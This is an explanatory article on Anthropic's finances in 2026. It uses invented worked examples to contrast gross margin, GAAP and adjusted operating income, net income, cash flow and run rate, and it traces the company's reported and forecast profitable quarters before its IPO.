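# Anthropic's claim of a second straight profitable quarter, September 2026

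## How Anthropic earns and spends money, and four ways to measure its profit

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, founded by seven people in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks for paying individuals and businesses. In September 2026, weeks before its first sale of shares to the public, Anthropic told some existing shareholders that it would report a second straight quarterly profit. This was an "adjusted" profit, which leaves out some costs. Companies routinely publish more than one profit figure for the same period, but Anthropic's figures differ by an unusually large amount. Two standard measures of its 2025 loss are about $34 billion apart.

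Most of the public information about Anthropic's accounts comes from its S-1, the registration document a US company must file before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. An S-1 contains audited accounts and a long list of risks. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, and Reuters described the contents of a draft in late September. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26.

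### What Anthropic sells, and through whom

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from metered use of Claude, in which a business connects it to its own software and pays by the token (a short piece of a word) for the text that goes in and comes out. The rest comes from subscriptions. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put the metered share at roughly 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has never sold advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

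Metered sales can grow or shrink very fast. A customer that finds a new use for Claude can immediately use more of it, but many of Anthropic's contracts also let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The company has responded by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that accept multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend. Anthropic also depends heavily on a few big accounts. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), an article that summarizes Reuters' reporting on the draft S-1.

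Customers can buy Claude from Anthropic directly or through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) describes each of the three companies as an investor, customer, cloud provider, distributor and competitor at once. For example, a business might pay Amazon for Claude, Amazon would pass money on to Anthropic, and Anthropic would pay Amazon for the computers that run Claude.

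Sales through a marketplace can also be booked in two ways. Suppose a customer pays $10 for Claude through a cloud company, which keeps $2. Anthropic could book the sale "gross", as $10 of revenue and $2 of cost, or "net", as $8 of revenue. The profit is the same either way, but the gross method makes the business look larger. According to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, Anthropic is understood to book some cloud sales gross, while OpenAI books some of them net. Comparisons of the two companies' revenue are therefore rough.

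### What it spends money on

Anthropic's largest cost by far is compute, or computing capacity, which comes mostly from AI chips in data centers. According to Dina, compute and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025. Anthropic has mostly rented this capacity from cloud providers, which own the buildings and the chips.

The company uses compute mainly for training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs the finished model each time a customer sends a request. The difference matters for profit because inference costs rise and fall with use, while training costs depend on how ambitious the next model is and would exist even without customers.

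Staff are another large expense. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), and it pays them partly in cash and partly in shares. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) listed sales, marketing and partnerships as another main group of costs.

### One invented quarter, measured four ways

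To show how the profit measures differ, the table below applies each one to the same quarter at an invented AI company with $100 of revenue. The numbers are made up, and the example ignores taxes.

| Item | Amount | Does cash move this quarter? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from customers | +$100 | Yes |
| Inference for customers | −$30 | Yes |
| Training and research compute | −$35 | Yes |
| Salaries | −$12 | Yes |
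| Shares granted to staff | −$12 | No |
| Sales, marketing and partners | −$14 | Yes |
| Shares given to charity | −$3 | No |
| Interest earned on savings | +$2 | Yes |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes | −$40 | No |
| Deposit on next year's compute | $15 | Yes, but it becomes a cost next year |
| Chips bought outright | $5 | Yes, but the cost falls over several years |

Analysts often start with **gross margin**, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product. Here the direct cost is $30 of inference, so the gross margin is 70%. If training also counted as a direct cost, the margin would be 35%. The figure in Palazzolo's headline, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, fits the narrower definition that excludes training, because by Kahn's figures the cost of serving customers was about 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026. A high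 gross margin means that each extra sale brings in more than it costs to serve, but total sales may still not cover the company's other costs.

**Operating income** is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. It follows GAAP, the standard US accounting rules required for a company's filed accounts. The invented company's running costs, from inference to the charitable gift, total $106, so it has an operating loss of $6.

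**Adjusted operating income** adds some costs back to that figure. Anthropic adds back stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, as Franzen explained. Doing the same here adds $15, which turns the operating loss of $6 into an adjusted profit of $9. GAAP does not define this measure, so each company picks its own adjustments. The case for leaving out stock-based pay is that granting shares uses no cash, and that the accounting cost can swing with the share price for reasons unrelated to selling AI. One objection is that employees accept the shares in place of salary, so the company would probably have to pay more cash to keep its staff if it stopped granting them. Granting shares also leaves every other shareholder owning a smaller part of the business.

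**Net income** is what remains after every item, including interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. The invented company earned $2 of interest but recorded a $40 loss on its convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. Suppose investors once lent it $10 on these terms, and the shares they could claim are now worth $50 because the company has become much more valuable. The company now owes its noteholders something worth $40 more than before, and accountants record that increase as a loss. The net loss is $44. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described the same effect at Anthropic and noted that no cash leaves the company. Existing shareholders still bear a real cost, because noteholders will get valuable shares for a small loan.

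**Cash flow** measures money actually received and paid. The invented company collected $100 from customers and $2 in interest. It paid $91 for compute, salaries, sales and partners, plus a $15 deposit on next year's compute. Its operating cash flow is therefore −$4. Subtracting the $5 it spent on chips gives its free cash flow, −$9. Its cash burn is $9, the amount by which the cash it paid out exceeded the cash its business brought in.

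The timing of payments can reverse that result. If the company had paid no deposit and its customers had paid $15 in advance for next year's service, operating cash flow would have been +$26, while operating, adjusted and net income would have stayed the same. An adjusted profit is therefore weak evidence about whether a company is using up its cash, and one quarter of strong cash flow is weak evidence that the underlying business makes money.

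### Run rate and revenue

Fast-growing companies also like to quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example one month's revenue times twelve. If a company's sales are $1 in January, $2 in February and so on up to $12 in December, its revenue for the year is $78, but its December run rate is $144. Both numbers are correct, but $78 is what the company actually sold that year, while $144 is what it would sell in a year if every month matched December.

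Anthropic's 2025 figures show the same gap. Its run rate was $4 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and $9 billion at the end of the year, according to Patience (2026) in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Its booked revenue for the whole year was $4.585 billion. A run rate calculated from one month's sales reaches $9 billion if that month brings in $750 million, and monthly sales were far lower for most of 2025. Parekh gave first-quarter revenue as $376 million, or about $125 million a month.

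A run rate is useful when sales are climbing, because last year's total quickly goes out of date. But it holds only if customers keep buying at the latest pace, which is less certain for metered sales than for long contracts. It also leaves out costs, so it can rise even as a company's losses grow.

### Why AI developers ran at a loss

The first reason is training, which a developer pays for before the model earns anything. Accounting rules generally treat research spending as a cost when it happens, instead of spreading it over the years in which the model sells. In another invented example, a model costs $10 to train in year one. In year two it brings in $30 and costs $10 to run, so it earns $10 over its life. But in year two the developer also spends $40 training a successor, so the accounts for that year show a $20 loss, even though the model on sale has earned more than it cost.

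Some people conclude from such arithmetic that AI companies' losses are a form of investment, and that profits will appear once training budgets grow more slowly. That may be right, but only if each new model earns back its cost and a developer can slow down without losing customers to a rival with a better model. If no developer can skip the next model without losing customers, training looks much more like an ordinary running cost.

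The other reason is that developers reserve compute long before they know how much they will need. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025. Much of that capacity was already under contract, so the bill did not move with demand. When a company's sales jump, its revenue rises more than its costs, but when sales disappoint, it still has to pay for capacity it may not use.

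Reserving too little capacity is also expensive. Anthropic has at times wanted more than cloud providers would supply, according to Franzen. It can rent more at short notice, but this costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals, as Anthropic acknowledged in a passage quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic therefore has to guess its sales years ahead, and its long-term contracts now total hundreds of billions of dollars.

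Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed this tension in an interview for a December 2025 magazine profile, which Fortune (2026) later quoted. He said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center, because revenue shows up in black on an income statement and a data center in red. "It's better to make money than just to lose money," he said. But in the S-1 it filed ten months later, Anthropic warned investors that it expected its losses to continue.

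### The position at the start of 2026

Anthropic had been selling Claude for three years by then, and its revenue had grown from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. Its operating loss had also grown, from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Dina. In 2025, Anthropic therefore spent about $2.76 for every dollar of revenue.

The net loss for 2025 was far larger, at $41.965 billion. About $34 billion of it was an accounting charge for financing that could later convert into Anthropic shares, like the $40 item in the invented quarter. Anthropic ended the year with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments.

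Anthropic's compute costs appear to have fallen relative to revenue during 2025. Parekh calculates that the company spent about $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that by the fourth quarter Anthropic was collecting between 67 and 69 cents of revenue per dollar of compute. That is roughly $1.45 to $1.50 of compute per dollar of revenue, so compute alone still cost more than customers paid.

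The operating loss grew during 2025. Rijo reported a loss of $2.135 billion for the first half, which leaves about $5.9 billion for the second. Compute explains only part of the increase. Subtracting the half-year figures from the full-year ones suggests that Anthropic's other operating costs rose from about $1 billion in the first half to more than $4 billion in the second. On these numbers, there was good reason to expect another large loss in 2026.

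OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's closest rival, was losing more money on a larger business. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, the writer Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited 2025 statement, and the Financial Times verified them. On revenue of $13.07 billion, OpenAI lost $20.92 billion from operations and $60.4 billion once every other item was counted. Anthropic's operating loss was slightly larger relative to its revenue, at about $1.76 per dollar, compared with $1.60 at OpenAI. The gap would be a little wider if Anthropic booked more of its cloud sales net, as OpenAI does, because its revenue would be smaller and its loss unchanged.

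## May to August 2026: the first profitable quarter is forecast and reported

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic told investors that it probably wouldn't make a full-year profit until 2028 at the earliest. On May 20, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported much better projections, which Anthropic had shared with investors during a funding round. The company expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter (Q2), which ended on June 30, up from $4.8 billion in the first (Q1). It also expected its first operating profit, of $559 million. Reuters reported the same profit figure, citing a person familiar with the matter (Quartz, 2026).

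The quarter was about half over at that point, so a large part of the forecast concerned sales that had not happened yet. Anthropic was also trying to sell shares. Investors reportedly had 48 hours to say how much they wanted to buy, according to Analytics Drift's *Anthropic Projects First Profitable Quarter With $10.9 Billion in Q2 Revenue*.

### Whether the forecast profit followed GAAP

The $559 million was almost certainly an adjusted figure, although most headlines called it an "operating profit", which normally suggests a GAAP one. PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges*, a summary of the Journal's report, said the figure included the cost of training models but excluded stock-based pay, whereas GAAP operating income has to include both.

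The May reports do not settle the rest of the definition. *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, by the technology writer Zitron, quotes the Journal's caution that it was "unclear what accounting methods" Anthropic had used for its revenue and costs. It is also unclear whether the forecast left out charitable contributions, as the adjusted profit in the S-1 does.

These exclusions may well have made the difference between a profit and a loss. The research firm Sacra put Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for Q2 at 19%, which works out to a profit of about $2.2 billion. Anthropic later filed a GAAP operating profit of $974 million, so the excluded costs came to roughly $1.2 billion. If they had been that large in the May forecast, an adjusted profit of $559 million would have meant a GAAP operating loss of more than $600 million.

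### How compute costs fell behind revenue

Anthropic spent 71 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue in Q1 and expected to spend 56 cents in Q2. Its spending on compute was still rising quickly, but revenue was rising faster. The table below shows what the May figures imply. The last column shows what would have happened if compute had continued to take 71 cents of each dollar.

| | Q1 | Q2 forecast | Q2 at 71 cents |
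|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.80bn | $10.90bn | $10.90bn |
| Compute | $3.41bn | $6.10bn | $7.74bn |
| Left after compute | $1.39bn | $4.80bn | $3.16bn |
| Other costs, without stock-based pay | More than $1.39bn | $4.24bn | $4.24bn |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss | $0.56bn profit | $1.08bn loss |

Revenue grows by $6.1 billion between the two quarters and compute spending by only $2.7 billion, so each extra dollar of sales adds about 44 cents of compute cost and leaves 56 cents for salaries, marketing and everything else. If compute spending had grown at the same rate as revenue, Anthropic would have lost about $1.1 billion on the same sales.

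According to The Daily Upside's *Pre-IPO, Anthropic Shows Up OpenAI with Surprise Profit Projection*, timing was probably the main reason compute grew more slowly. Anthropic had been slower than OpenAI to sign very large data center deals, so when demand jumped, it served far more paying use with a limited amount of reserved capacity. It also relied mostly on Google and Amazon chips, which cost it less than Nvidia's, and it had fewer free users to support.

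Some of these advantages could last, but not the benefit from timing, because once a company has filled its spare capacity, it needs more chips to sell more. Anthropic was already close to that point. Demand sometimes exceeded its capacity, and it had to limit some customers' use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab*. As another possible explanation, Zitron guessed that Anthropic had cut back on training to free up chips for customers.

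The filed accounts suggest that the ratio fell even further than Anthropic had forecast. Its compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion on revenue of $16.286 billion, or 55 cents per dollar of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If the Q1 figure was 71 cents, the Q2 figure must have been about 48 cents, assuming that the May projections and the S-1 counted the same costs as compute.

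The ratio also depends on how Anthropic books sales through cloud marketplaces. Patience reported that Anthropic uses the gross method and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. If the cloud company keeps $2 of a $10 sale that takes $5.60 of compute, compute costs 56 cents per dollar of gross revenue but 70 cents per dollar of net revenue.

### What customers were buying

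Most of the growth came from businesses, and especially from programmers. Companies adopted Anthropic's coding tools rapidly in early 2026, and customers also gave Claude longer "agentic" tasks, in which the model works through many steps on its own. These tasks use far more tokens than a short question and answer, so a customer on metered pricing can pay much more without adding users.

Patience estimated that about 80% of revenue came from businesses. The number of customers spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to over 1,000 by early April. One large buyer, the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, announced in May that it would give Claude to more than 30,000 employees.

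Anthropic's best-known coding product is Claude Code, which can write and edit software with little supervision. In February, its run rate was over $2.5 billion out of a company total of $14 billion, or a little under a fifth of sales. Coding as a whole probably accounts for a larger share, because many businesses also pay for Claude inside other companies' programming tools.

Some customers were also paying more for the same work. Anthropic charged the same price per token for its new model, Opus 4.7, as for the previous version, but the new model split text into more tokens. According to an analysis cited by The Decoder from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, actual costs rose by 12% to 27% for prompts of more than 2,000 tokens. That increase would have helped revenue, but it is far too small to explain sales that more than doubled in three months.

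Dario Amodei told a developer conference in May that the growth had become "too hard to handle" and that he hoped for "some more normal numbers".

### The SpaceX discount and the warning about later quarters

On the day the forecast became public, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, published its IPO filing. In it, SpaceX disclosed a contract for Anthropic to rent computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Anthropic would pay "a reduced fee" in May and June 2026, while SpaceX was still bringing the capacity online.

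Those two months made up most of the quarter in which Anthropic expected its first profit. Zitron argued that the discount had created the profit, and that the company's costs would go back to growing in line with its revenue once the discount ended. The filing did not give the size of the discount, but two months at full price would have cost $2.5 billion, so a discount of about 22% would have equaled the entire $559 million.

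However, Anthropic was also getting less capacity during those months, which explains part of the lower fee. Zitron's argument is also weaker for the profit Anthropic eventually made. To account for all of the roughly $2.2 billion in adjusted profit, SpaceX would have had to waive nearly 90% of the full price. A reduction of about 40% would have accounted for the GAAP operating profit, so the lower fee may have mattered much more for that figure.

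Zitron also doubted the revenue. In March, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had told a court under oath that the company's revenue to date exceeded $5 billion. Zitron found this impossible to reconcile with reports of $4.5 billion for 2025 and $4.8 billion for Q1 alone. Anthropic's revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 totals $5.012 billion in the S-1, so Rao's statement would fit if it covered sales only through the end of 2025.

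Anthropic had given investors its own warning along with the forecast. News outlets described it in noticeably different terms:

- The Journal wrote that the company "might not remain profitable for the full year", in a passage quoted by Zitron.
- The Daily Upside wrote that it likely wouldn't be profitable for the whole year.
- Engadget's *Anthropic is reportedly about to have its first profitable quarter* went furthest, reporting that it didn't expect a profit in the quarters that followed.

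The Journal's wording is the best guide, because the other two outlets were summarizing its report. Its warning is about the full year, which includes the Q1 loss, so Anthropic could miss a profit for 2026 and still make one in Q3.

The reason for the warning was planned spending on compute. At the full price, the SpaceX contract alone would cost $3.75 billion a quarter, or 34 cents for every dollar of the revenue forecast for Q2. If Anthropic's other compute costs stayed the same, it would need up to $6.7 billion of additional quarterly revenue to keep compute costs at 56 cents per dollar of revenue. It had also agreed to take large amounts of new capacity from Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. Either side could end the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave if demand fell, but it was short of capacity and had little reason to do so.

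Outside analysts disagreed about whether the profitable quarters would continue. Curry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Reportedly Reaches Profitability as Claude Wins Over Businesses* that it would be surprising if they did. In July, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that estimates AI companies' finances product by product, forecast a Q3 profit of more than $1 billion (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*).

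### The funding round and the confidential filing

On May 28, about a week after the forecast leaked, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the funding round, raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. Cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of the total, including $5 billion from Amazon. The new valuation was about two and a half times the $380 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic in February, less than four months earlier. It was also higher than OpenAI's, which was $852 billion.

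Anthropic's announcement included a run rate, which had passed $47 billion earlier in May, but no profit figure. The company had told investors about the $559 million privately, and the public still knew of it only through the press.

On June 1, Anthropic said it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that reviews share offerings. It had not yet set a price or a number of shares, and said the submission gave it "the option to go public" once the review was complete. A confidential draft lets a company respond to the SEC's questions before competitors and the public can see its accounts. The company must publish the document at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where it presents the offering to investors.

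People could therefore argue about Anthropic's profit for several months without seeing its accounts. In *Anthropic's S-1*, an early June review of the public record, Smalera (2026) concluded that nobody outside the company and its auditors could yet evaluate Zitron's argument about compute costs.

### The August figures

The first results for the completed quarter appeared in mid-August. Anthropic told prospective investors that its Q2 revenue was more than $11.5 billion, up from $4.73 billion in Q1 and $787 million a year earlier, according to documents described in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). Revenue had grown more than 14-fold in a year and was about 6% above the May forecast. The documents also showed positive adjusted operating income. The figures were preliminary, and Anthropic declined to comment.

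Press accounts of the documents did not give the amount of the profit, which led to some confusion. Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic posts its first profitable quarter* reported adjusted income of roughly $559 million, apparently presenting the May forecast as the result. The actual adjusted profit was about four times that. Williams (2026) later read the full S-1 and confirmed in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company made its first operating profit in Q2.

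Anthropic's revenue run rate reached $65 billion by the end of July, about seven times its level at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*. OpenAI's was $40 billion, though the two companies may not measure revenue the same way.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* used the new figures to check the older run rate. Four quarters at $11.5 billion come to $46 billion, close to the $47 billion Anthropic announced in May. A business growing steadily through the quarter should show roughly this match, since sales in the middle month would be close to the monthly average. The match makes the run rates more believable but doesn't help in judging the profit. At the July pace, a full quarter would bring in about $16.3 billion, so Anthropic could expect much higher revenue in Q3 even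 if growth stopped.

### Doubts about the word "adjusted"

By August, investors expected Anthropic to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion or more. In *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, Gerut (2026) calculated that the company would need annual profits of about $59 billion to $79 billion to be priced like the average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. Four quarters like Q2 would produce about $9 billion, even on the adjusted measure.

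Gerut also warned that Anthropic's operating profit and net income could differ substantially. She mentioned interest and taxes. Convertible notes were probably a bigger concern, because the jump in valuation to $965 billion would cause another large accounting loss on them.

Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital, whose fund owned a stake in OpenAI, told Gerut that he would first check how the S-1 defined revenue and other key metrics. Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital told Gerut that the main difficulty in valuing Anthropic was deciding "what metrics make sense for this company".

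Enterprise DNA claimed, more specifically, that the adjusted profit left out stock-based pay and the cost of training compute, spread over time. If that were true, the profit would be very weak evidence that Anthropic could pay for its next model. But PYMNTS had reported in May that the forecast included training costs.

In early September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which relied on filings, company statements and market data instead of press reports, still found no public document that defined "adjusted" or gave a profit margin. It warned that any claim of profitability would be weaker if the definition excluded training or the falling value of computing equipment. The S-1's exclusions turned out to be narrower, and it counted training as a cost.

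## September 2026: what Anthropic told its shareholders

On Sunday, September 13, 2026, the Financial Times (FT) reported that Anthropic had told shareholders to expect the third quarter to be its second in a row with positive adjusted operating income. Its story relied on several unnamed sources. A day later, CNBC ran the same news based on two sources, according to *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026). Only a small group of shareholders had received the message, according to *IPO在即，Anthropic连续两季度盈利* (董), a detailed summary of the FT story on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

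Anthropic's message was a forecast, because Q3 ran until September 30 and still had 17 days left. The company shared it privately, and the public learned of it from unnamed sources. Some of those sources may have had a financial interest in the story, since the shareholders who heard the forecast owned stock that was about to be priced in the IPO.

Coverage soon dropped these qualifications. The Irish Times' *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (2026), a reprint of the FT story, left the word "adjusted" out of its headline. 董's headline, roughly "Anthropic profitable for two quarters running as its IPO nears", treated the Q3 profit as already made. By September 17, with almost two weeks of Q3 left, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an opinion piece critical of Dario Amodei, had listed two consecutive profitable quarters among Anthropic's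 achievements.

### How firm the forecast was

A forecast this late in a quarter is usually fairly reliable. When the FT's story appeared, 75 of the quarter's 92 days had passed, and Anthropic probably had most of its figures for July and August. In May, by contrast, it had forecast its first profit with about half of that quarter left.

The remaining risk was mostly to revenue, because many customers could cut their use at short notice while much of the compute bill was fixed by contract. At the July run rate of $65 billion, 17 days of sales were worth about $3 billion. If those sales had been 10% below plan, Anthropic would have lost about $300 million of revenue and saved little on costs, which could have erased a very small profit but not one in the billions.

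But the reports did not give the size of the expected profit, so "positive" could mean $1 million or $3 billion. Anthropic had reported more than $11.5 billion of revenue and an adjusted profit for Q2, and its sales had kept growing in July. Without knowing the size of either quarter's profit or how much stock-based pay Anthropic had left out, readers in September could not tell whether it would make a profit under GAAP.

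They also had little evidence on whether the profit would last. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, wanted to know how many customers stayed and how long their contracts ran, and expected both figures in the S-1. He said the available numbers were "all over the place" and that outsiders did not know how Anthropic tracked them.

The forecast proved correct by the adjusted measure Anthropic used. Its filed accounts later showed an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion for Q3, as well as the $567 million operating loss that Rijo reported.

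### Two definitions of "adjusted"

Reports differed on which costs Anthropic had excluded from its adjusted figure. According to 董, the FT reported that it left out stock-based pay and other non-cash costs. Dina wrote that Bloomberg had described the excluded costs as exceptional or one-time items.

The first definition depends on whether a cost uses cash, and the second on whether it is likely to recur. They therefore differ on stock-based pay, which uses no cash but recurs every quarter, and on a lawsuit settlement, which uses cash but may never happen again.

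The choice can turn a loss into a profit. If the invented company from the start of this reference, which had $100 of revenue and an operating loss of $6, also paid $4 to settle a lawsuit, its operating loss would be $10.

| | Excluding non-cash costs | Excluding one-time costs |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | −$10 | −$10 |
| Shares granted to staff | +$12 | No change |
| Shares given to charity | +$3 | No change |
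| Lawsuit settlement | No change | +$4 |
| Adjusted result | $5 profit | $6 loss |

The table counts the charitable gift as a recurring expense. If it were a one-time expense, the loss in the last column would be $3.

Both definitions also leave the company some discretion. The falling value of computer chips is a non-cash cost too, so a company that owned its data centers could leave out a large expense by excluding every non-cash item. A company that had to rent extra compute in a hurry might exclude the added expense as exceptional. Anthropic rented expensive short-term capacity in Q3, but the definition in its S-1 does not exclude that cost.

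The FT's version turned out to be much closer to the filed definition. Readers already had some reason to prefer it in September, because PYMNTS had reported in May that Anthropic's profit forecast excluded stock-based pay. But someone who read only Bloomberg's description could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was covering all of its regular costs, including everything it paid its staff. That reader would have missed the roughly $1.2 billion in costs that Anthropic excluded in Q2.

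### The gross margin above 80%

The FT also reported that Anthropic's gross margin was above 80%. Anthropic calculated it before deducting two large expenses: the cost of training its models and the revenue it shared with partners that distribute Claude, including Amazon.

An example with $100 of sales gives a rough idea of how much the two expenses matter. It rests on these assumptions:

- Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue, including sales through cloud marketplaces.
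- Inference costs $20, so the starting margin is exactly 80%.
- Half of the sales go through cloud marketplaces. The actual share was 48% in the first half of 2026.
- The marketplaces keep 20% of those sales. This rate is invented.
- Training costs $30. Compute took about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue in Q2, which would leave 28 cents for training and other research after 20 cents of inference.

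| | Cost | Money left | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| After inference | $20 | $80 | 80% |
| After payments to partners | $10 | $70 | 70% |
| After training | $30 | $40 | 40% |

The last $40 has to pay for salaries, other marketing, offices and everything else. The partners' cut makes a modest difference. The middle figure would be 75% if they kept 10% of marketplace sales and 65% if they kept 30%. Training matters more and can change quickly. In Q1, when compute took 71 cents of each dollar, the same calculation would have left only $19.

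If Anthropic booked sales using the net method, it would record $90 of revenue instead of $100, and the same $70 of profit would be a margin of about 78% instead of 70%. Comparisons with OpenAI's margin could therefore be off by several percentage points, even before including training costs.

### Whether training belongs in the margin

The usual reason for leaving training costs out of gross margin is that the margin measures what a company keeps from each additional sale, and an additional sale does not add to those costs. A drug company likewise leaves the cost of its laboratories out of the gross margin on its pills. Including training would also lower the margin whenever a developer started an ambitious new model, even if existing customers were as profitable as before.

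But by that reasoning, the payments to partners should count too, because they rise with every marketplace sale, much as inference costs do. Anthropic books them as a sales and marketing cost, so gross margin excludes them. In the example, a direct sale of $100 leaves $80, while a marketplace sale leaves $60, so 70% is a better figure than 80% for how much an average extra sale brings in.

The best argument for including training costs is that the 80% margin would probably not last long without training, because rivals would offer a better product or charge less for an equally good one.

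Training and inference are also hard to separate. A developer can often spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. If $10 of extra training saved $10 of inference in the example, gross margin would rise from 80% to 90% with no change in profit. The same chips can often do both jobs, so the company has to decide how to divide their cost between the two.

It is probably most useful to look at both margin figures. The higher one helps predict what happens when sales grow, and the lower one gives a better idea of whether the business can pay for its next model.

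Dina was right that both September figures left out some large costs, but they left out different ones. The margin excluded training and partner payments, while the adjusted profit excluded stock-based pay. Those omissions from the margin do not weaken the profit forecast, because operating income, adjusted or not, is calculated after partner payments, and the May forecast had counted training as a cost.

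### Why Anthropic told so few people

US law limits what a company can say in public before an IPO. The Securities Act of 1933 generally bars a company from offering shares until it has filed a registration statement, and a confidential draft does not count. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that builds interest in the stock. If Anthropic had published its profit forecast in September, the SEC could have treated it as an illegal offer and delayed the IPO.

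Companies may still announce that they plan an IPO if they stick to a few basic facts, so Anthropic's June announcement was a brief blog post with no details about the listing (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO amid rapid growth*, 2026).

A wider exception covers private talks with large investors. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2019, a company can meet institutions such as pension funds and asset managers before it files publicly, and give them written material, to find out whether they would buy. Bankers call this "testing the waters". The company is still liable for false or misleading statements, and what it tells these investors must not conflict with its registration statement.

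Anthropic had started such meetings by August, led by its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao. People familiar with them said the early ones were high-level and covered neither specific financials nor a valuation, according to GDN Online's *Anthropic revenue surges 14 fold in Q2*. Around the same time, Bloomberg saw documents that gave prospective investors the Q2 revenue. Perhaps some investors received more information than others, or the documents gave more detail than the meetings.

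Private companies routinely send shareholders financial updates, often because the investment contract requires it. A public company that gives important information to selected shareholders generally has to release it to everyone, but that rule did not yet apply to Anthropic.

董 wrote that Anthropic had planned to publish its S-1, including its accounts, in the week before the FT's story, but postponed it to show the documents to a small group of investors and answer their questions first. This would let Anthropic learn what confused or worried them and better estimate the price they might pay.

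Anthropic had to publish its financial statements at least 15 days before the road show. For a listing at the end of October after a road show of about ten days, the deadline was roughly October 5.

Even then, the accounts might not have covered Q3. Under SEC rules, a company going public can generally use quarterly accounts for a little over four months after the quarter ends, so accounts to June 30 would have remained valid until about November 11. Anthropic could have listed in October with full accounts for Q2 and only an estimate for Q3. Investors would then have had to decide whether to buy before they could check the second profitable quarter.

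### The worry about cash and the $2 trillion valuation

The FT presented the message as an attempt to ease concerns about cash burn before the IPO. Investors had long doubted that AI developers could turn heavy spending on compute into lasting profits, and 董 wrote that two profitable quarters directly addressed that doubt.

The adjusted profits were an improvement on 2025, but they did not count deposits on future capacity or the full price of equipment bought outright, the payments most likely to grow. In the 11 months through August, Anthropic agreed to $517 billion of compute commitments covering 14.8 gigawatts of capacity, according to a report by The Information cited in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). That is about eight years of sales at the July run rate.

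Randall wrote that the company was also considering selling up to $100 billion of shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and was in talks with the chipmaker Nvidia about an investment of up to $10 billion. According to Dina, Anthropic hoped to match or beat the IPO record, which SpaceX had set earlier in the year by raising $86.3 billion. All these plans were preliminary. Fortune (2026) had reported in August, citing the FT, that Anthropic had not formally set the $2 trillion valuation.

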